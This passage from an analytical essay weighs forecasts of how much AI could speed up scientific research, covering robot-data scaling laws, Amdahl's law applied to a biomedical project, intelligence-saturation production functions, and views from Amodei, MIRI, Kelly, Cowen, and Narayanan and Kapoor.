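| 1,000 | 30% | 20% |
| 10,000 | | 28% |
| 20,000 | 71% | |
| 100,000 | | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | | 53% |

Zheng and colleagues write that they saw no diminishing returns, but this is true only per doubling of the data. Their formula for the error in predicting human hand movements is

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

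D is defined as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so D presumably means thousands of hours. Each doubling of the hours reduces the error by the same 0.002, so each further reduction of that size takes twice as many new hours as the last. The formula gives zero error at about 3 million hours, which is impossible for behaviour as variable as people's, so the trend must flatten before then.

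An average score can also hide sudden changes on individual tasks. Dyna Robotics' robot never turned a key in a lockbox after training on 100,000 hours of data or less, but succeeded 90% of the time after training on a million. Neither side of the dispute could have predicted that from the smaller datasets. The company now talks of training on 10 million hours, which would add about 11 percentage points to the average score if it kept rising as it has.

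Besides gathering more hours of data, developers can gather better data. Generalist found that the quality and variety of data matter more than volume, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that variety helps in addition to duration. *EgoStudy* (2026) got better results from recordings of complete actions with detailed descriptions. Recordings of people may even be better than the same number of hours from robots, as the full title of *HumanScale* (2026) claims.

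Training on large datasets has reduced how much data a robot needs for each new task. With about an hour of robot data per task, Generalist's GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on three tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor succeeded 64% of the time, and a model with no earlier training 19%. Better algorithms and more data both contributed to the improvement. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a later model that succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data per task, it reached 83%. Generalist ran these tests itself, on tasks it chose. By contrast, *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* found that existing robot models performed poorly on 23 unfamiliar tasks in simulation.

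These results support Forethought's claim that a system can learn a new task from few examples, though only after an enormous amount of earlier experience. The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours of lessons also has earlier experience, since by 16 she has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Dyna's million hours are about 11 times as much, yet its robots are much less capable than a teenager.

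### Checking digital methods on physical tasks

Forethought's plan is to develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few physical ones, and repeat. Reed asks how anyone could recognise a good general method without a varied set of real problems. For short physical tasks, at least, the test is practical. Zheng and colleagues usually gave each trained model ten trials per task, which is too few for fine comparisons. If a robot succeeds in seven of ten trials, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%. Engineers would need about 290 trials of each method to distinguish one that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 80%. At two minutes a trial, all 580 trials would take one robot about 19 hours, or ten robots about two hours.

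Engineers can also use a surrogate, as doctors do. In *EgoScale*, the error in predicting human movements closely tracked how well the robot later performed, so a computer could compare models without moving a robot. But the comparison covered only five dataset sizes. An AI that searched thousands of methods for the lowest error might find one that predicts people's movements well but controls a robot badly, which is Reed's worry. Occasional trials on real robots would reveal the problem, but they would take some time.

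### Skills whose results take years to appear

GEN-1.5's memory covers only the last 30 seconds, so it can learn from a demonstration only if the whole task is very short. Head cameras could record much longer tasks, but 300 years of experience gathered in parallel over four months contains no stretch longer than four months, so it can't show whether a decision turns out well ten years later. Transformer gives the example of running a company successfully for decades, where even people can't reliably predict what will work.

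Old records can fill part of the gap. Company archives contain decisions from ten or twenty years ago and their results, though often not the reasons for them or the alternatives managers rejected. People also learn to make such decisions from very little feedback. An executive with a 30-year career can see the full results of only three successive ten-year plans, and relies heavily on other people's histories. An AI that learned as efficiently as she does might reach her level from the same records. To become much better than any person, it would probably have to wait for the results of decisions nobody has tried before.

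### Who will share the data

Many of the most useful records belong to companies that may refuse to share them. If a manufacturer trained an AI on its methods, its competitors could soon be using the same AI. Forethought acknowledges that companies refuse by default today, and that AI suppliers attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects companies to become more willing because an AI company could offer more than the data are worth to their owner, or train a separate AI that only that owner can use. Employees might still resist being replaced, and owners might not trust the AI company to keep its promise. But once one firm in a competitive industry automated its work, the others would find it hard to keep refusing. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in such industries within a year of the software explosion.

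Exclusive deals would slow learning, because no AI would be trained on all the data. If ten firms each held 2,000 hours of recordings and shared none, each AI would learn from a tenth of the total. If the score in EgoScale rose by the same amount with each doubling of the data, a tenth of the data would give a score of about 40% instead of 71%. The loss would be smaller if every AI started with the same large public dataset and needed a firm's recordings only for the last, specialised part of the job.

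Reed thinks the owners of such data have more power than they realise. He cites Ukraine, which holds records from its war with Russia, as a country that uses this power. An AI company that could not reach an agreement with data owners might build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras, though he expects this to be slow and very expensive. Collecting data may be easier in science, where start-ups such as Periodic Labs are already building their own laboratories and can record everything that happens in them.

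## How much research as a whole could speed up

A research project can include weeks of reading, months in a laboratory, a wait for cells to grow and another for journal reviewers. AI would probably shorten these parts by very different amounts. A rule from computing shows how much faster the whole project would become.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl warned that adding processors to a computer would help less than many engineers hoped, because some steps in a program have to run one after another. If a share p of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

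1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a fraction p of a task's time is sped up by a factor of s, the whole task can never become more than 1/(1 − p) times faster, however large s is. For example, a program that can use extra processors for 95% of its running time can run at most 20 times faster. By the same arithmetic, AI could make research a hundred times faster only if it sped up the work that now takes at least 99% of research time.

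Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but in 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. Researchers could do this too. If analysis took almost no time or effort, a biologist running a three-month experiment might measure every gene in her cells instead of ten, and she would learn much more in the same three months.

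### A 36-month project

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biomedical research:

total time = compressible time / speed-up factor + non-compressible time

One example is a three-year project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of mental work, from reading to writing up, and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are taken up by biological processes that nobody can speed up. The table gives the length of the project in months.

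| | Laboratory work at today's pace | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work at today's pace | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The twofold gains are estimates for current AI, and the larger ones are for future systems that need little or no supervision. In the best case the project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of its original length. Infinitely fast thought and laboratory work would save only another 0.6 months, because the biological processes would still take three months. Their share of the project's length rises from 8% in the original to 83% in the 3.6-month version.

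A different method could break this limit. A one-month test that answered the same question would cut the fastest version of the project to 1.6 months, about 22 times faster than today. The formula also describes a single project that goes ahead as planned. Better reasoners would start fewer projects that fail, although Luuk's bound suggests that better choices alone could not eliminate the remaining tests.

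The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of 20 published figures. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for human editors, which is 75 to 300 times faster. Another did a full cycle of computational research in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. The published factor for that system is 150 to 300, but this counts nights and weekends as working time, and with 40-hour weeks it would be 35 to 70. People who used AI assistants for professional writing or programming worked only about twice as fast.

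The highest figures therefore describe particular tasks that AI did almost alone, and a project contains many other tasks. If a tenth of the mental work became only twice as fast and the rest became 100 times as fast, the project would take 4.8 months instead of 3.6.

Some of the time that Hebenstreit and colleagues count as mental work is spent waiting. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. AI reviewers could remove most of that delay if journals accepted them. Other scientists can often read a paper before its review finishes, so review may delay the project's official end more than it delays the next project.

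### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge these factors against projects they had led. Those projects lasted six years on average, and mental work took up 73% of that time. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for carrying out experiments. Seven also thought a 100-fold speedup was too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered about designing experiments thought it was too high for that too. The researchers were more hopeful about paperwork, and half found a 100-fold speedup plausible for preparing manuscripts.

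All eight expected that the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

Eight people are a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from senior researchers, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. They know better than most people what goes wrong in a laboratory, but they are not necessarily experts on what future machines will be able to do.

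Even if their doubts are justified, and mental work becomes only 10 times faster and laboratory work only 5 times faster, the project would take 2.4 + 1.8 + 3 = 7.2 months, which is still five times faster than today.

### When more intelligence stops helping

Economists describe a similar limit with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector. A standard way to combine intelligence I with physical inputs P is

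Y = [a·I^r + (1 − a)·P^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, a is the weight of intelligence, and r measures how easily one input can replace the other. When r is below zero, the two are complements, like the planes and pilots in Amodei's comparison. However large I becomes, output then cannot exceed

(1 − a)^(1/r) · P

If r is −1, a is 0.5, and both inputs start at 1, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it above 2. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Their example is cooking, which needs both a cook and a recipe. They know of no recipe that dramatically increases how much people enjoy food.

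When r is −1, the formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law, with a as the share of time spent thinking and I as the factor by which thinking speeds up. Thinking takes two thirds of the 36-month project, so a is two thirds, and speeding up thinking alone could make the project at most three times as fast. If thinking were infinitely fast, the project would take 12 months.

The ceiling depends heavily on r. The next table keeps a at 0.5 and P at 1.

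| r | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 5.3 | 16 |
| close to 0 | about 10 | extremely high |
| 0.5 | 30 | no limit |

Kording and Marinescu take their value of r from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, and laboratories may be quite different. They also cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that each additional researcher now adds less to science. The IQ finding is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the differences in intelligence between people are small compared with how far a superintelligence might exceed them. Additional researchers may also be adding less because the remaining ideas are harder to find, even where laboratories have plenty of equipment.

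One reply is that P can grow. If physical inputs increase tenfold, so does the ceiling, and Binder forecasts that robots will build more robots, which would increase inputs by much more than tenfold. However, more equipment mainly raises throughput, so any one project would not necessarily finish sooner.

Another reply is that people can reorganise work to need fewer physical inputs, as Boeing did when it replaced many wind tunnel tests with simulations. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. Intelligence would then replace physical inputs more easily, and the limit would rise or disappear. Their argument for the limit is convincing for a fixed way of working, but it doesn't predict how long researchers will keep working that way.

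### Research that needs no experiments

Some fields need almost no physical inputs except computers, so they suggest roughly how fast research could go without experiments. DeBardeleben uses the degree-diameter problem from mathematics. The problem is to find the largest number of points a network can have if each point has at most d links and every point can be reached from any other in at most k steps. With three links and two steps, the answer is ten. For most larger values the answer is unknown, so mathematicians keep a table of the largest networks found so far for 126 combinations of d and k.

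The table's log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, covering 80 of the 126 combinations. Many AI-assisted systems for mathematics appeared at about the same time. DeBardeleben cautions that the log is incomplete for earlier years and that the count does not establish that AI caused the increase. The count also treats all records alike, whether a new network has one more point than the previous one or a thousand more. Still, he thinks the new records show how fast a field can move when computers both propose answers and check them exactly.

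More thinking can bring diminishing returns even when no experiments are involved. DeBardeleben describes a study by Pal and colleagues of an AI system that generated hypotheses by connecting concepts for up to 2,000 steps. After a few hundred steps, its new concepts were no further from the starting point than earlier ones, although it kept finding new connections among them. A new starting point or a physical test might then be more useful than another step.

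If reasoning becomes cheap, DeBardeleben expects four other things to become scarce:

- good choices about which questions to pursue;
- access to the physical world;
- validation, which means establishing what the evidence supports;
- institutions with the authority to act on a result and take responsibility for it.

He considers the objection that choosing questions and validating claims both involve reasoning, so better AI should make them easier too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that reasoning cannot supply, such as a new measurement or an institution's authority. This suggests that physical access and authority are the more basic shortages. Choosing well matters so much partly because access to instruments is scarce, and validation often requires measurements.

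### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argues that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could increase their rate at least tenfold. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made years earlier, and many do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

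His example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. But some of that time went on necessary experiments. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA in 1987, but did not show that it helps protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later. Better reasoning might have saved many of the 25 years, but probably not all.

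The estimate also requires the rest of biology to speed up as much as major discoveries do. If major discoveries drive half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half stays at its old pace, progress becomes only 5.5 times faster. Amodei expects most of the other progress to follow from the major discoveries. He also assumes that AI can both direct laboratory work and analyse its results, but the data needed to teach it practical skills may be slow to gather.

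Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. He doubts that so much could happen in a single year because experiments take time and some must follow others. If every discovery needed five successive six-month rounds of experiments, none would arrive in the first two and a half years, but thousands might arrive soon after. His forecast therefore depends on discoveries needing fairly few rounds and on a great deal of work being done in parallel.

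### Systems far beyond human ability

On the forum LessWrong, readers of Amodei's essay objected that he seems to imagine AI systems only slightly smarter than the best scientists. One argued that AI would keep improving well beyond that level and vastly expand its own computing power. This reader expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpassed the best human experts in 2027 and developers went as fast as possible. That would take about 33 doublings in eight years, or one every three months, while Binder's automated economy would double only about once a year.

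Another reader argued, more modestly, that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people, even without nanotechnology. That seems plausible for work like the protein project, which spent little of its time on incubation. Robots would help much less with a study that has to follow mice for two years.

Amodei had partly anticipated the objection. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks other limits will make the extra intelligence less and less useful. He also writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the fastest that society could absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast may reflect how much change he thinks people would accept as well as what is technically possible. An Anthropic employee who commented on Amodei's essay gave 30% to 40% odds that powerful AI would lead within 5 to 10 years to much more radical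 technologies, such as nanotechnology and structures that collect a star's energy.

The case that AI will far surpass human ability is fairly strong. *The Problem*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out that programs went from losing to the weakest Go professionals to beating the strongest within a year. But an AI can practise Go entirely inside a computer, so the example is weak evidence of how fast it could learn biology.

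Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast enough thinker would find ways to wait less. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* suggests combining tests and creating a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could control it directly instead of sending instructions to laboratory staff. This would remove some human delays, but the bacterium would still need time to grow. Their view depends on most of today's waiting being avoidable, either because existing data contain the answer or because a faster test exists. That is true of some problems, but neither they nor their critics have shown how many.

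### Slower forecasts

In an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He criticizes a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins online and has a working nanodevice two days later. Kelly objects that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading the scientific literature.

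Part of the scenario has since come true with AlphaFold 2, though it relied on decades of experimental data. Nobody has built the nanodevice. Kelly goes too far when he claims that testing a simulation takes as much time as the process it represents. The battery researchers tested their predictor in a few months and then used it to avoid many slow tests. But Kelly is right that the first test of a simulation often has to run at the process's normal pace.

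Cowen's doubts are mostly about people and institutions. In his blog post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), a reply to Amodei's essay, he writes that he considers human imperfections and legal limits more of an obstacle than Amodei does. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, until the FDA improves, its rate of approval would determine how quickly new drugs became available.

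He also uses the O-ring model, in which the weakest part of a process limits the result. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If people do one of ten essential steps and get it right only half the time, the process succeeds at most half the time, however well AI does the other nine. The argument no longer applies where people hand the tenth step to AI too.

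Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the economy would be about 16% larger after 30 years than without AI. But research could become much faster long before it affected economic output that much. Cowen's forecast is compatible with a tenfold speed-up in some sciences, provided the rest of the economy is slow to use the results.

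The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Cowen by saying that a farmer in 2000 BC could have used the same argument about bottlenecks to dismiss the growth that followed the Industrial Revolution. Cowen replied that he hoped he and the farmer would agree. The farmer would have been right for more than 3,700 years before growth accelerated. The comparison shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but not how soon.

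The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They expect separate delays in inventing better AI methods, building useful products and getting people to change how they work. In another essay that year, they asked whether AI could slow science by producing more papers than scientists can absorb. The eight biomedical researchers had a similar worry about new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on people remaining in charge of research and its uses. If AI systems could read one another's results and run the next experiments themselves, human habits would matter less.

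Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that prominent disputes about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, not factual ones about the technology. This describes the exchange between Cowen and Patel quite well. But researchers can investigate some of the other assumptions, for example by counting how many rounds of experiments past discoveries needed or measuring how much of a project's time was spent waiting.

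### One technology at a time

Most of these forecasts cover whole fields or the whole economy. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) write that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to develop. They suggest choosing one technology, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. They could think of only one public example, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build. He found that the system could double in weeks, much faster than his estimate for the whole economy, so the doubling time depends heavily on what the robots have to build.

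Engineers have sometimes worked out what was possible long before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Denain and Ho acknowledge choosing successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also did not predict how long reaching space would take.

Denain and Ho argue that an estimate of what a billion AI systems at the level of the best human experts could do would be useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If those systems could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they could not, a superintelligence still might, by finding a method they had missed.

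A rough estimate of this kind is possible for a drug that prevents heart attacks. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that reported finding a drug candidate for lung fibrosis in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. Suppose the heart drug would otherwise take five and a half years to find, and then needs a large trial lasting four and a half years and a one-year review. The table shows times in years and leaves out the smaller early trials.

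| Case | Finding the drug | Large trial | Review | Total | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Faster discovery and review | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Also a much better drug and ten times as many hospitals | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Also discovery ten times faster again | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 15 |

The much better drug prevents half of all heart attacks instead of a fifth, so its trial can show a benefit after far fewer of them. The half-year trial also requires a drug that works almost immediately and a regulator willing to accept six months of safety data. Without those conditions, making discovery another ten times faster would reduce the total only from 6.1 years to about 4.8.
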